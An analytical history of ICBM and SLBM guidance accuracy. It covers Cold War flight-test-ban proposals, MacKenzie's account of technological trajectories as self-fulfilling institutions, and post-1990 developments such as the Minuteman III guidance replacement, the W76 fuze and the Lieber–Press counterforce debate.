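- **Boost.** Each country would list the length, diameter and total impulse (thrust added up over time) of its missile stages, and could not fly anything that matched. If it already used missile stages for space launches, inspectors would count and tag them, and the country could use them up on space trajectories.
- **Release.** A rocket could not release objects with the weight and change in velocity of a known re-entry vehicle.
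- **Re-entry.** Nothing could re-enter at a warhead's speed or manoeuvre towards a target. Spacecraft have no need to do so, and Sherman remarked that it would be bad for astronaut morale.
- **Guidance.** Inspectors would look inside missiles and space vehicles.

Guidance was the hardest to police, which was a problem for a treaty meant to freeze accuracy. Slocombe, who had worked on SALT II, replied to Sherman that a country could learn a good deal from disguised tests, then abandon the treaty and finish the work with a quick series of open ones. He thought that making every space launcher different from a missile would be very expensive, and that the two would still share technology.

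A satellite launch can test gyroscopes and accelerometers under thrust, but under Sherman's rules it could not test the release of warheads or their fall through the atmosphere. In the MX, the guidance unit caused only about 1 per cent of the missile's inaccuracy, so space launches would have tested a part that hardly needed improving. The loophole would have been more useful to a country whose instruments were still poor.

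A crude missile may also need so few tests that a ban gives no useful warning. The analyst Henry Sokolski pointed out that Iraq tested its Al-Husayn, a modified Scud, only once before using it in war, and that nobody detected the test. This is a serious objection to using test bans to stop the spread of missiles, but it matters less for accuracy, because nobody can estimate a CEP from one flight.

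### Late starts, simulation and ageing

Critics could argue that missiles were already accurate enough to threaten silos, so a freeze would preserve the danger. The strength of this objection depends on the year. A freeze in 1981 would have left American submarine missiles with a CEP of about 460 metres, compared with 90 metres by 1990. Potter (1977) called a similar idea, that MIRV testing had a "point of no return", one of the more persistent myths about SALT.

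Unlike MIRVs, accuracy can keep improving after any one series of tests, so even in 1993 there were still improvements to prevent. The Navy was considering a Trident II with non-nuclear warheads for destroying bunkers, and these warheads would have had to land within five to seven metres of the target. Lumpe argued that the Navy could not achieve such accuracy without flight tests. That November the Navy flew a Trident II with at least two conventional warheads.

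Simulation was a more lasting problem for supporters of a ban. Hussain argued that the American space industry had learned to build very reliable launchers with almost no flight tests by including many backup systems. Lumpe replied that backup systems are dead weight on a missile and would cost too much. Space launches also take place in good weather, after many technicians have checked the rocket, and each launch is a test that engineers learn from.

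She accepted that better computers and ground instruments had reduced the number of flights missile designers needed. A fixed quota would therefore have become less restrictive over time. Simulation is good at showing how known errors combine to affect accuracy, but it is poor at finding errors that nobody has included. A ban on flight tests would probably have slowed refinement of a familiar missile and made a radically new one very risky to build.

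The armed services worried more about ageing. Missiles sit for decades, and without test flights the services might not notice that some had stopped working. Lumpe replied that the annual test flights were too few to reveal most changes, and that inspection and ground tests were the main protection.

The numbers support her. If a missile's reliability fell from 90 to 70 per cent and the Air Force flew seven a year, as it planned for the MX, about one year in three would bring no more than one failure. A missile that was still 90 per cent reliable would do that well in 85 per cent of years. It would take several years of flights to reveal the decline. Ground tests had meanwhile found that the bonding material inside some Minuteman motors was deteriorating. The Air Force also kept its Titan missiles on duty until 1987, although Dombey reports that it last flew an operational test of one in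 1969.

### Half-rusted missiles

Supporters of a ban went further, claiming that less reliable missiles would make the world safer. Sherman argued that deterrence works best when missiles are "semi-rusted", so that governments can expect only 30 to 70 per cent of them to work. A first strike must destroy nearly all of the enemy's missiles, while retaliation needs only a modest number of warheads to get through. Doubt about whether missiles will work should therefore discourage an attacker more than it weakens the threat of retaliation.

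The calculation in the table tests this for an attacker who aims two MX-type warheads, from different missiles, at each of 1,000 silos that can withstand 2,000 psi. The victim still has 1,000 warheads at sea and fires them at cities. Missiles on both sides are equally reliable and fail independently.

| Reliability | CEP (metres) | Silos that survive the attack | Warheads that reach cities in reply |
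|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 14 | 900 |
| 90% | 150 | 60 | 900 |
| 50% | 100 | 260 | 500 |
| 50% | 150 | 340 | 500 |

Sherman's claim holds up well. Reducing reliability to 50 per cent leaves nearly twenty times as many silos intact, while retaliation would still destroy the attacker's country. Losing accuracy has an even more lopsided effect. Raising the CEP from 100 to 150 metres lets four times as many silos survive but makes no difference to an attack on a city.

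But the attacker can compensate for unreliable missiles by using more warheads. With reliability at 50 per cent and a CEP of 100 metres, six warheads for each silo would leave only about 18 silos intact. Lower reliability therefore protects silos only if a treaty also limits warheads, or if the attacker has few to spare.

Missiles may not fail independently, either. Slocombe warned that a test ban would "breed concerns about massive undetected problems with the force", meaning a fault that might disable every missile of a type. Suppose each government thinks there is an even chance that all its missiles are useless. An attacker then has an even chance of destroying nothing and suffering full retaliation. The victim also has an even chance of being unable to reply, but an attacker that relied on this would be risking its own cities. The possibility of a common fault therefore still discourages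 attack, if the attacker weighs the risks this way.

Slocombe expected such worries to create pressure to use the missiles early or, more probably, to abandon the ban. Lumpe found it hard to see what he meant by early use, and a leader who doubts his missiles does seem to have little reason to fire them. She answered the prediction about abandoning the ban by saying that any arms-control agreement might someday be broken. But a flight-test ban itself creates a reason to leave, because confidence in the missiles falls every year and each government may fear that its own are deteriorating faster than its rival's.

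The doubt may not reassure the other side much either, because a prudent defender could still fear an attack that the enemy no longer had the confidence to launch.

### The same idea applied to North Korea

Analysts later proposed test limits for North Korea, mainly to keep its missiles unreliable rather than inaccurate. 38 North's *Why a Formal End to North Korean Missile Testing Makes Sense* (2019) examined early Soviet and American long-range missiles. On average, these missiles failed more often than they succeeded in their first ten flights, then succeeded 74 per cent of the time in the next ten. Reliability began to improve consistently only after about 16 flights. North Korea had flown one type of ICBM twice and another once.

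All three flights had gone steeply upwards and come down nearby. A missile flying to the United States would follow a much flatter path and experience different stresses. Nobody outside North Korea knew whether the dummy warheads had survived re-entry, and North Korea's own engineers may not have known either. Wright added that North Korea would probably use a blunt re-entry vehicle, which would heat up less because it slows down high in the atmosphere, but could miss its target by tens of kilometres.

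Unreliability weakens a small arsenal's ability to retaliate much more than it weakened the superpowers'. 38 North assumed that 40 per cent of North Korea's missiles would work and that the United States would fire four interceptors at each, every one with a 50 per cent chance of success. Each missile would then have a 2.5 per cent chance of getting through, and North Korea would have to launch about nine for a 20 per cent chance of landing one warhead. 38 North expected North Korea to have perhaps twelve missiles. More tests might raise reliability to 80 per cent, and four or five missiles would then be enough. 38 North gives two, which does not follow from its assumptions. If all the missiles shared a fault on the flatter path, none would get through.

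A test ban could therefore protect American cities by undermining North Korea's deterrent, so North Korea has a strong reason to refuse one. It has still stopped testing for long periods. Wright describes a moratorium on flight tests that began in September 1999, while talks with the Clinton administration were going well. In March 2005, North Korea announced that it no longer felt bound by the moratorium, blaming the Bush administration's lack of interest in talks. It resumed testing in July 2006. It declared another halt in 2018 and began testing ICBMs again in 2022.

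## Explaining the trend as an institution

People who proposed limits on flight tests assumed that missiles became more accurate only because engineers kept working on them. Some economists' accounts of technical change seemed to leave less room for choice. In 1977 Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter wrote of "natural trajectories" in technology, and in 1982 Giovanni Dosi developed the idea. They were explaining innovation in industry, but the steady decline in missile errors looks like a good example of what they meant.

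### Two meanings of "natural"

Nelson and Winter wanted to know how firms decide what to work on. They drew on the economist Herbert Simon's idea that firms follow routines for as long as the results are satisfactory. They preferred this to the standard assumption that a firm chooses whichever technology will earn it the most profit. Winter pointed out that no firm can do that, because it would have to know which information was worth getting before it had the information. When a routine's results disappoint, a firm looks for something better close to what it already does. A drug company tries compounds similar to one that has worked, and an aircraft designer changes a few features of the last successful design. Each search starts where the previous one ended, so many small searches can add up to decades of change in one direction.

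Minuteman's guidance improved in much this way. MacKenzie objected mainly to the word "natural", which is ambiguous. It can mean that people do something as a matter of course, or that nature brings it about whatever people do. "Trajectory" adds to the confusion. Someone who throws a stone chooses its direction, but after that physical forces alone determine where it lands. The metaphor suggests that people choose a technology's direction at the start and technical forces determine its course from then on.

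Dosi sometimes wrote as if technical change sustained itself, for example when he said that an established path "shows a momentum of its own". MacKenzie replied that a lasting pattern of technical change does have momentum, but that the momentum is never its own. If the guidance engineers had stopped work, missiles would not have become any more accurate.

MacKenzie did have some sympathy for the economists. They were arguing against colleagues who thought market forces could shape technology without limit, and he agreed that nobody can shape it at will. But he worried that calling a trend natural would discourage people from asking what kept it going.

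### A belief that helps to make itself true

MacKenzie himself argued that a technological trajectory is an institution and works partly as a self-fulfilling prophecy, a belief that helps to bring about what it predicts. The usual example is a false rumour that a bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. Sociologists once treated such cases as pathological, but Barry Barnes argued that all social institutions work like this. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because he expects other people to accept it from him, and he is right as long as nearly everyone expects the same.

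For missiles, the argument begins with planning. An officer who writes the requirements for a missile due in ten years has to guess how accurate missiles can be by then. If he expects errors to halve, he may make that forecast a specification by asking for a CEP half as large, and contractors who want the work have to promise it.

People then acquire a stake in the trend. Laboratories hire specialists, companies build clean rooms, and officers make careers in guidance. MacKenzie thought these ordinary motives explained a great deal. In a passage that Downes quotes in *Response 9*, he writes that the typical daily concern "is not Armageddon, or even the Russians", but finishing the job, winning the next contract and keeping rivals off one's turf. Downes also mentions a guidance expert who said of a star tracker, "I could provide it, so I should provide it", though one of his superiors disagreed.

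In a competitive market, such interests cannot sustain a trend for long if customers do not want it, as Draper found when he tried to sell airlines more accurate navigation. MacKenzie similarly argues that a factory owner who puts another goal ahead of profit will see the firm shrink or fail unless something protects it from competition. He thought military funding had protected American machine tool makers. Missile guidance had the same protection because its customers were armed services spending public money.

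Some people disliked accurate missiles because they might make a first strike attractive. According to MacKenzie, these people often felt unable to oppose greater accuracy because they assumed that it was inevitable and, in particular, that no arms-control agreement could stop it. His example is Ruina's Senate testimony. When such people keep quiet, funding continues, missiles become more accurate, and the prediction that accuracy will improve comes true. MacKenzie claimed only that their failure to object was one factor that made the trend possible.

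The same process can make one technology better than its rivals. The economist Brian Arthur showed that a technology can improve because people adopt it, since each adoption brings experience and money for research. A small early lead, won for any reason, can then become overwhelming. Inertial guidance fits this pattern well. It was probably less accurate than radio guidance in 1960, but the Air Force chose it because radio stations were vulnerable. Thirty years of spending then made it extremely accurate. Nobody knows how accurate radio guidance would have become with the same money.

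### When it is worth objecting

Simple arithmetic shows how a belief could silence opponents. Suppose that stopping a programme is worth *B* to someone, that opposing it costs *c* in time, money or reputation, and that she thinks the chance of success is *p*. Opposition is worthwhile only if

*pB* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*B*

If someone thinks stopping the programme would be worth twenty times the sacrifice of opposing it, she will oppose it only if she thinks the chance of success is above 5 per cent. If she thinks it is 2 per cent, she will keep quiet, even though she would gladly make the sacrifice if she expected to win. If everyone who shares her values also shares her pessimism, nobody will object.

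Such pessimism is self-fulfilling if the real chance of success depends on how many people object. Suppose that each potential opponent will act only if the chance of success is at least some minimum, and that these minimums are spread evenly from 5 to 25 per cent. Suppose also that the real chance of success rises in proportion to the share who take part, reaching 40 per cent if everyone does.

| Chance of success that people expect | Share who oppose the programme | Real chance of success |
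|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 0% |
| 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 10% | 25% | 10% |
| 12% | 35% | 14% |
| 30% | 100% | 40% |

If people expect an 8 per cent chance, the real chance is only 6 per cent. Once they realise this, some drop out, the chance falls again, and soon nobody is left. If they expect 12 per cent, the real chance is 14 per cent, which attracts more people until everyone takes part. The same people, with the same values and the same drawbacks to taking part, can end up silent or running a strong campaign, depending on the chance they expected at the start.

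These numbers are invented, and the calculation overstates one person's influence. A citizen who cares only about results should count only what her own letter adds, and one more letter to a senator hardly changes the outcome. Ordinary people therefore have even less reason to act than the calculation suggests, though a senator such as McIntyre had much more reason than they did.

The arithmetic also raises a difficulty for MacKenzie. If the real chance of success had been only 4 per cent even with everyone taking part, everyone would still have kept quiet, and they would have been right to. Silence therefore can't show whether a trend is unstoppable or people merely believe it is. To find out, one has to look at what happened when people did object.

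Opponents objected several times. The government cancelled SABRE and Poseidon's star tracker in 1969, while Congress was growing uneasy about accurate missiles, and McIntyre lost the 1974 vote on Minuteman III by only 49 to 37. MacKenzie's argument requires that opponents had more than a tiny chance of success, and these cases suggest that they did. But the cases also show that many opponents spoke out, so although belief in inevitability may have reduced the opposition, it did not eliminate it.

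### Chips, supercomputers and failed prophecies

MacKenzie thought the same process operated in computing. Moore's Law, as formulated in the mid-1960s, was that the number of components on the most advanced microchips doubles every year. Starting from a single transistor in 1959, annual doubling gives 65,536 components by 1975. In the 1990s MacKenzie wrote that the pattern had held remarkably well, although the doubling time had perhaps lengthened a little. He thought companies used the expected rate to decide what to develop and where to invest, which helped to keep the rate up. Dosi had called Moore's Law almost a "natural law" of the industry. MacKenzie complained that he could find almost no published research on its causes.

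He had more direct evidence about supercomputers, the fastest machines of their day. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the field expected speeds to increase tenfold every five years, or by about 58 per cent a year. The designer of one such machine, the ETA10, told MacKenzie that he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor, the Cyber 205. He asked an expert on microchips how much of this would come from faster components, and the answer was a factor of about four. That left

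10 / 4 = 2.5

so he planned to gain the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once. He had worked out a basic feature of the machine from the expected trend.

The expectation also restrained designers, because everyone used the expected rate to judge how much ambition was realistic. A more ambitious machine would have been more likely to fail. It would also have cost more, and few supercomputers sold for over $20 million. A designer who aimed for a hundredfold increase would have had trouble with his managers and financiers.

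This is good evidence that people plan by trends, but it comes from one designer. MacKenzie had not yet interviewed Seymour Cray, the best-known designer of supercomputers, or his Japanese competitors, so he had to infer how they reasoned. Computing also lacked the opponents who matter in the missile case, since everyone involved wanted faster machines and denser chips.

The mechanisation of factory work is a closer parallel. Workers feared for their jobs and skills, and some managers disliked the expense and uncertainty. But both groups assumed that other firms and countries would mechanise, and that a firm which refused would go out of business. Advocates of accurate missiles could make the same argument about the Soviet Union.

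MacKenzie conceded that many technological predictions fail even when widely believed. In the 1960s many people expected supersonic airliners to replace ordinary ones, but today's airliners fly no faster than those of 1960. Honeywell's laser gyroscope met its target seven years later than its engineers had forecast. A shared belief can keep people working on a problem, but it cannot guarantee that a solution exists or is affordable. The prediction that missiles would keep getting more accurate came true for thirty years partly because gyroscopes, accelerometers and gravity maps could be improved.

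### France, China and the Soviet Union

Foreign missile programmes are a second test of technological determinism, after aircraft navigation. Physics is the same in every country, so if technology develops by its own logic, different countries should end up with much the same missiles.

France and China both built long-range missiles with inertial guidance, but MacKenzie found that neither pursued accuracy for counterforce the way the United States did. Their forces were too small for counterforce to make sense. Suppose a country has 20 warheads and its enemy has 1,600 missiles in silos. Even if every warhead destroyed a silo, 1,580 missiles would survive to retaliate. Such a country gains far more from making sure its few missiles can survive and reach a city.

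A determinist could reply that France and China were at an earlier stage of the same trend because they started later and had less money. The comparison cannot rule this out, but it fits the American evidence that an organisation seeks accuracy when it has small, hardened targets to destroy and enough warheads to make the attempt worthwhile.

The Soviet Union is a more important case because it did pursue accuracy. Soviet and American engineers both started from the V-2, but they developed different instruments. Soviet designers favoured bearings supported by pressurised gas from an outside supply, and found north with a gyrocompass outside the missile. They also had to work around weak onboard computers. One way to do this, called "fly-the-wire", is to keep the missile on a path calculated before launch instead of having it calculate a new one in flight. In his review of the book, Zimmerman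 concluded that engineers with the same starting point and similar ideas do not necessarily reach similar solutions, and that it is hard to say whether the Soviet or American solutions were better.

This shows that physics did not dictate the design of a guidance system, but it does not show that the trend toward accuracy could have gone differently. Soviet missiles also became more accurate, without Draper or the rivalry between the U.S. Air Force and Navy. The Soviet case therefore supports MacKenzie's account of the details of the technology but is somewhat hard to reconcile with his account of the trend.

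His evidence about the Soviet Union was also thin. He had interviewed many of the Americans who designed, bought and argued about guidance systems, but for the Soviet side he relied on open technical literature and what Western analysts had inferred. He could describe some of the instruments but could say little about who had wanted them or why.

The New York Review of Books reported that experts generally considered American missile guidance a generation ahead of Soviet guidance, but even their basic estimates of accuracy varied. Soviet test results that became available later show that Soviet missiles were less accurate than many Americans had feared. In the late 1970s the improved versions of the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 showed CEPs of about 400 metres, and Soviet planners assumed 350 to 400. The Soviet Union did not deploy missiles with a CEP of about 220 metres until 1988. By then the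 United States had had a more accurate Minuteman III for at least five years and the MX for two.

### An arms race or a strategy

Many people explain the trend as a race in which each superpower reacted to the other. Rivalry with the Soviet Union mattered, since without it Congress would not have paid for a thousand Minutemen. It also helps explain why both superpowers sought accuracy while France and China did not, because each superpower had hundreds of silos to aim at and enough warheads to try to destroy them.

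Soviet accuracy is a poor explanation for American improvements, because American engineers were usually ahead, as they were with MIRVs. The Air Force may have been reacting to Soviet silos, which were harder to destroy than earlier targets, but the Navy faced the same silos and for many years chose not to aim at them.

Fear of Soviet missiles became more important later. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) describes how the Soviet modernisation programme of the 1970s made the United States feel increasingly vulnerable. This fear rested partly on American estimates that considerably overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. With a CEP of 375 metres, one SS-19 warhead would have had only a 36 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, compared with the 63 per cent calculated earlier for a CEP of 250 metres.

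A Soviet threat to American silos also did not require the United States to build more accurate missiles. It could have put more of its warheads on submarines, made its ICBMs mobile or accepted that some of them were vulnerable. Putting the very accurate MX into existing Minuteman silos did not make it any safer from attack. The arms race explains why Americans felt they had to do something, but not why they chose to build more accurate missiles.

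Another explanation is that the government decided on a strategy and bought the missiles to carry it out. MacKenzie called this political determinism and rejected it as well. The explanation fits some decisions. Burke ordered the Navy to plan for attacks on cities, and Schlesinger later pressed it to make its missiles more accurate. The explanation fits Minuteman less well, because that missile became steadily more accurate under McNamara's policy of assured destruction and kept improving after Nixon's assurances to Brooke.

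Strategy explains the trend much better if it means the Air Force's war plans rather than the president's declared policy, since accuracy often improved before that policy called for it or even against it. MacKenzie's explanation differs from the one based on war plans less than he suggests. The Air Force wanted to destroy military targets, had the money to try, and trusted engineers who told it that smaller errors were possible. Expectations about the future mattered most in that trust, because requirements depended on what people thought could be built, and nobody would have written a requirement for a CEP of a hundred metres in 1955.

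### Critics of the book

MacKenzie's book won the Fleck Prize of the Society for Social Studies of Science. *Donald MacKenzie's Inventing Accuracy and the Science Wars* (Chaudhury, 2019) places it in the 1990s disputes between scientific realists and scholars who studied how scientific facts come to be accepted. But some of the sharpest criticism of this kind of work came from people who were also suspicious of determinism.

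Langdon Winner, an American political theorist, attacked social constructivism in a 1993 essay, "Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty". Social constructivists explain the form of a technology by the groups that designed it, bought it and fought over it. Winner complained that they described where technologies came from but neglected their effects on people. He also thought they overlooked choices that never reached the agenda and offered no moral grounds for opposing anything. He saw only one helpful insight in their work, that choices are available and outside forces do not fix the course of technology in advance.

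Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, answered an earlier version of this attack, which Winner had delivered as a lecture in 1991. Aibar argued that constructivists are relativists only in method. They decline to explain a technology's success by saying it was the most efficient, but they can still judge it good or bad for a given purpose. He also concluded that if people other than engineers have already shaped a technology, nothing in principle prevents weaker groups from doing so too, at any stage. Winner had suggested that determinism was a straw man. Aibar replied that this might be true among scholars, but that determinism was still powerful outside universities. The arms-control debate supports him, since Ruina and Kissinger's staff both treated greater accuracy as more or less inevitable.

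Winner's charge about consequences does not fit *Inventing Accuracy*, which is largely about whether better guidance makes nuclear war more likely. Zimmerman even called its viewpoint "extremely dovish". The charge about the agenda is more serious, because it suggests another reason why opponents were silent. People will not oppose a programme they have never heard of, whatever they believe about technology in general. Accuracy figures were secret, and Shapley's "technology creep" was easy to overlook. MacKenzie therefore needs a way to distinguish people who had given up from people who did not know about the programmes.

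Brian Martin, a scholar of science and technology at the University of Wollongong, admired MacKenzie's work but found a similar gap in it. In a 1997 review of *Knowing Machines*, he noted that MacKenzie and Spinardi had interviewed dozens of weapons designers, but apparently nobody from the peace movement, for a chapter on whether humanity could lose the ability to build nuclear weapons. According to the chapter, the conventional wisdom was that this could not happen. Martin replied that this had never been the conventional wisdom among peace campaigners, who had been trying to abolish the bomb since its invention.

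The same objection applies to accuracy. The nuclear freeze movement would hardly have demanded a ban on flight tests if its members had thought better missiles were unstoppable. Fatalism seems to have been more common among insiders. This narrows MacKenzie's claim but does not refute it, because insiders had more influence over guidance programmes than demonstrators did. Senators asked Ruina for his opinion, and Odeen wrote directly to Kissinger. If such people thought accuracy was beyond control, their belief could affect policy even if the public did not share it.

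Zimmerman, a physicist, thought the book's collection of missile data was a tremendous service to strategic analysts. He also accepted its main historical conclusion, that inertial guidance could have developed differently. He wrote that different choices might have led to cheaper and less accurate missiles, and perhaps to a more stable balance between the superpowers.

### Not inevitable, but could anyone have stopped it?

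Strong evidence supports MacKenzie's argument that greater accuracy was not inevitable. The Navy could have had more accurate missiles but declined them for about two decades, and one such case is enough to refute inevitability.

It is harder to show that belief in the trend helped sustain it. There is plenty of evidence that people held the belief, but much less that it changed what they did. The best example is probably Odeen's 1972 paper for Kissinger, which questioned the larger Minuteman warhead but not the better guidance, although the guidance was the greater threat to Soviet silos. This is what MacKenzie's theory predicts an adviser worried about counterforce would do. But it is only one paper, and Odeen may also have thought that guidance work was too far advanced to be worth opposing.

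Whether anyone could have stopped the trend is a separate matter. A trend can begin with a free choice and still be very hard to stop twenty years later, when laboratories, careers and war plans depend on it. MacKenzie's own theory implies as much, since institutions are durable. Opponents in Congress also had to win repeatedly, because the services could ask for the money again every year. If opponents had a 90 per cent chance of winning each annual vote, and the votes were independent, their chance of winning ten in a row would be

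0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about one in three. The two projects that the government cancelled in 1969 both came back, one in the MX and the other in Trident I.

A treaty limiting flight tests might have lasted longer than a vote in Congress, but neither superpower ever proposed one on its own to see whether the other would accept. A president could also have told the Air Force to stop planning attacks on silos, which would have removed the main reason for paying for greater accuracy. He would then have had to defend a policy of openly holding Soviet cities hostage. Zimmerman thought such a policy might have been more stable, but would have been harder to explain to the public than the problems with missile defence.

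## What happened to missile accuracy after 1990

MacKenzie wrote the epilogue to *Inventing Accuracy* in July 1990, as the Cold War, which had driven spending on accurate missiles, was ending. He had argued that missiles improved because particular organisations kept paying for better guidance. If he was right, the improvement should stop when those organisations lost interest or ran short of money, a prediction that later decades could test. MacKenzie thought the MX's floating sphere might be the last in the series of increasingly accurate guidance systems.

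### Minuteman III keeps its old instruments

In the early 1990s President George H. W. Bush cancelled the small mobile ICBM and a plan to put the fifty MX missiles on trains. The START II treaty with Russia would have eliminated the MX. The treaty never took effect, but the Air Force retired its last MX in 2005.

That left the less accurate Minuteman III as the only American ICBM. The Air Force had wanted to make it as accurate as the MX by fitting new inertial instruments, at a cost of $2.8 billion. According to GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (1993), the programme office said it could not improve the missile's accuracy without them, because software changes in the 1980s had already achieved all the accuracy the old instruments allowed. GAO asked whether the country still needed to destroy hardened targets and, if so, whether Trident II could do it alone. Officials replied that the answer depended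 partly on what happened to the START treaties.

The Air Force never bought the instruments. DOT&E's *Minuteman III Guidance and Propulsion Replacement Programs (GRP)*, a report for 2000 by the Pentagon's independent test office, gives cost as the reason. The Air Force replaced only the computer and other electronics, aiming to preserve the missile's existing accuracy.

Minuteman III is a fairly clean test of whether accuracy improves by itself. Northrop had already built instruments good enough for a CEP of about 100 metres, and the Air Force wanted something equivalent, but Minuteman III kept its old instruments because nobody would pay to replace them. The case is weaker evidence about whether anyone could have gone far beyond 100 metres. MacKenzie describes debates in the 1980s about a fourth generation of guidance instruments to follow the MX's. Draper's laboratory may have built prototypes,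 but Minuteman III still has instruments from the 1970s, so no American ICBM carries fourth-generation ones.

Even preserving accuracy was difficult. In November 1999, a Minuteman III with the new electronics missed by considerably more than the requirement allowed. The Air Force began full production a month later anyway. It relied on an accuracy model checked against years of flights with the old electronics, and argued that the new results fell within the normal range. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, was not convinced and asked for more flights.

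After seven flights the Air Force agreed that something was wrong. DOT&E's *Minuteman III Guidance and Propulsion Replacement Programs*, from 2003, describes two main errors in the software. One was that some navigation calculations cut off the last digits of a number where the designers had meant to round it. This sounds trivial, but rounding errors go in both directions and mostly cancel, while cutting off digits always errs in the same direction. If a computer adds up *N* positive numbers and stores each one in units of size *q*, the typical errors in the total are

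rounding: *q* × √(*N*/12)

cutting off: *q* × *N*/2

After 10,000 additions, rounding produces an error of about 29 units and cutting off produces one of about 5,000.

The other error was a small unwanted velocity in the calculations that pointed the warheads before release. Its effect depended on the missile's direction and trajectory. The errors reinforced one another on the usual test route from California to Kwajalein, but on other routes they might only have widened the scatter a little. The bias changed from route to route, as the critics of 1980 had claimed, although the test route made the missile look less accurate than it would have been in a war.

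Four flights with corrected software in 2002 and 2003 suggested that the bias was gone. DOT&E still found the missile slightly less accurate than required, but judged it more effective overall because it was more reliable. The Air Force finished installing the new sets in early 2008, at a total cost of $2.4 billion, according to Air Force Magazine.

Trident II does not seem to have become more accurate either. The estimate for 1990 was about 90 metres, and analysts in 2017 used about 100. Neither figure is official, and the difference is probably rounding.

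### The fuze that replaced better guidance

Trident II nevertheless became much better at destroying silos. The Navy's most common submarine warhead was the 100-kiloton W76, and in 2009 the Navy began to receive refitted W76s with a new fuze, the device that sets off the explosion. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) estimated that the new fuze roughly tripled the warhead's killing power without making the missile more accurate.

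The old fuze detonated the warhead at a fixed height. To destroy a silo that can withstand 10,000 psi, a W76 has to explode inside a dome-shaped space around and above it. At ground level the dome's radius is about 100 metres, roughly the same as Trident II's CEP, so about half the warheads would explode close enough. Many of the others would pass through the dome on their way down and explode beyond it.

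The new fuze uses radar to measure the warhead's altitude at 60 to 80 kilometres, before the air has slowed the warhead much. A warhead that is higher than planned would land beyond its aim point, so the fuze detonates it earlier, while it is still inside the dome. The fuze cannot correct for a warhead that hits the ground short of the silo, so planners aim about one CEP beyond the silo to make most warheads pass over it. Some warheads would still miss, partly because measuring altitude does not correct sideways errors.

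Kristensen and colleagues calculated that the new fuze gives a warhead an 86 per cent chance of destroying a 10,000 psi silo. Against a 2,000 psi silo the chance rises from 83 per cent to 99. In both cases, one warhead with the new fuze does about as well as three with the old one. The kill probability formula used throughout this history can convert that into an equivalent improvement in accuracy. If *n* independent warheads attack the same silo,

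kill probability = 1 − 0.5^(*n* × (lethal radius / CEP)²)

Tripling the number of warheads has the same effect as dividing the CEP by √3. The fuze therefore improved Trident II about as much as reducing its CEP from 100 metres to 58 would have.

Lockheed had started work on such a fuze in the early 1980s for Trident II's larger warhead, the W88. But the Navy had only about 400 W88s, and in the 1990s the Pentagon expected to lose the MX missile under START II, so it decided to give the W76 the ability to destroy silos too. By early 2017 American submarines carried about 506 refitted W76s. Russia had 136 missiles in silos, so aiming two warheads at each would have taken 272, just over half of the refitted warheads.

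Officials presented the refit as maintenance. The Obama administration had promised in 2010 not to give nuclear weapons new military capabilities, and the agency that builds them insisted that the refitted W76 had none. But the Pentagon wrote in budget documents that the fuze added "an efficient hard target kill capability" (*Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?*, Physics Today, 2017). Much the same ambiguity had let the Air Force describe better guidance as "normal evolutionary improvements" in 1970. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a laboratory director told Congress in 2014 that the fuze would also go into three new types of warhead, for missiles on land and at sea.

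MacKenzie's forecast held up well if it was only about guidance. The CEPs of American missiles nearly stopped improving for three decades. But most opponents of accuracy had objected to it because it threatened silos, and that threat kept growing. The armed services still wanted to destroy silos, and when better instruments became too expensive, they turned to the fuze, which was cheaper. A treaty that froze CEPs in 1990 would have allowed the fuze. A quota on flight tests might have delayed it, but probably not by much, since the Navy planned only five flights for it over eight years.

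### Lieber and Press and their critics

In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better accuracy and better sensors were making it possible again to destroy a country's nuclear forces in a first strike. They also argued that the United States should improve its ability to carry out such a strike and avoid reducing its arsenal.

Their shorter account, Lieber and Press (2018), *The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability*, compares American missiles in 1985 with those of 2018. The chance that one ICBM warhead would destroy a silo rose from 54 per cent to about 75. For the best submarine warhead it rose from less than 10 per cent to about 80. (A policy brief they wrote a few months earlier, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, has 90.)

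Starting the comparison in 1985 makes the recent change look larger than it was, because neither the MX nor Trident II was in service yet. By the estimates given earlier, a Trident I warhead had a 9 per cent chance of destroying a 2,000 psi silo, and a 1990 Trident II warhead had a chance of over 99 per cent. If one missile in five malfunctions, the Trident II figure falls to about 80 per cent. So almost all the improvement that Lieber and Press report for submarines could have come from a missile designed in the 1980s.

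A stronger argument is that accuracy lets an attacker aim more warheads at each silo. An attacker who wants to be sure of destroying a silo has to send several warheads, but these can destroy one another. They need to arrive at least three to five seconds apart to survive each other's blast and radiation. Six to eight seconds after an explosion near the ground, a dust cloud forms that would wreck any warhead flying into it. If the first warhead misses, there is time for perhaps one more before the dust protects the silo. If the first warhead hits, the silo is already destroyed, and if it malfunctions on the way, it usually makes no cloud. So when hardly any warheads miss, dust no longer limits how many the attacker can send.

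In Lieber and Press's model, a 1985 attack with two warheads on each of 200 silos would have left 42 intact, while a comparable attack in 2018 could destroy every one. If each warhead had an 80 per cent chance of destroying its silo, two per silo would still leave about eight intact, so destroying all 200 seems to depend on replacing missiles that fail. American crews have been able to retarget ICBMs within minutes since the 1990s and submarine missiles since the early 2000s, but Lieber and Press say they don't know whether American war plans use this ability.

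Several physicists objected that silos were no longer very important. Saperstein argued in a letter that submarines would survive any attack and could retaliate. In a letter published alongside it, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald accepted the technical point about accuracy but noted that only the United States and Russia kept a significant share of their weapons in silos. Lieber and Press answered that the U.S. Navy had at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and that aircraft shelters, bunkers and command posts are also hardened targets.

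The critics were right that Cold War successes don't establish how vulnerable submarines are now. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, found no technically valid basis for thinking American submarines were in danger. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, was more sympathetic, but thought secrecy had left Lieber and Press to speculate about modern submarines. He also noted their admission that their evidence on tracking mobile missiles, which came from North Korea's roads, did not carry over to countries as large as Russia and China.

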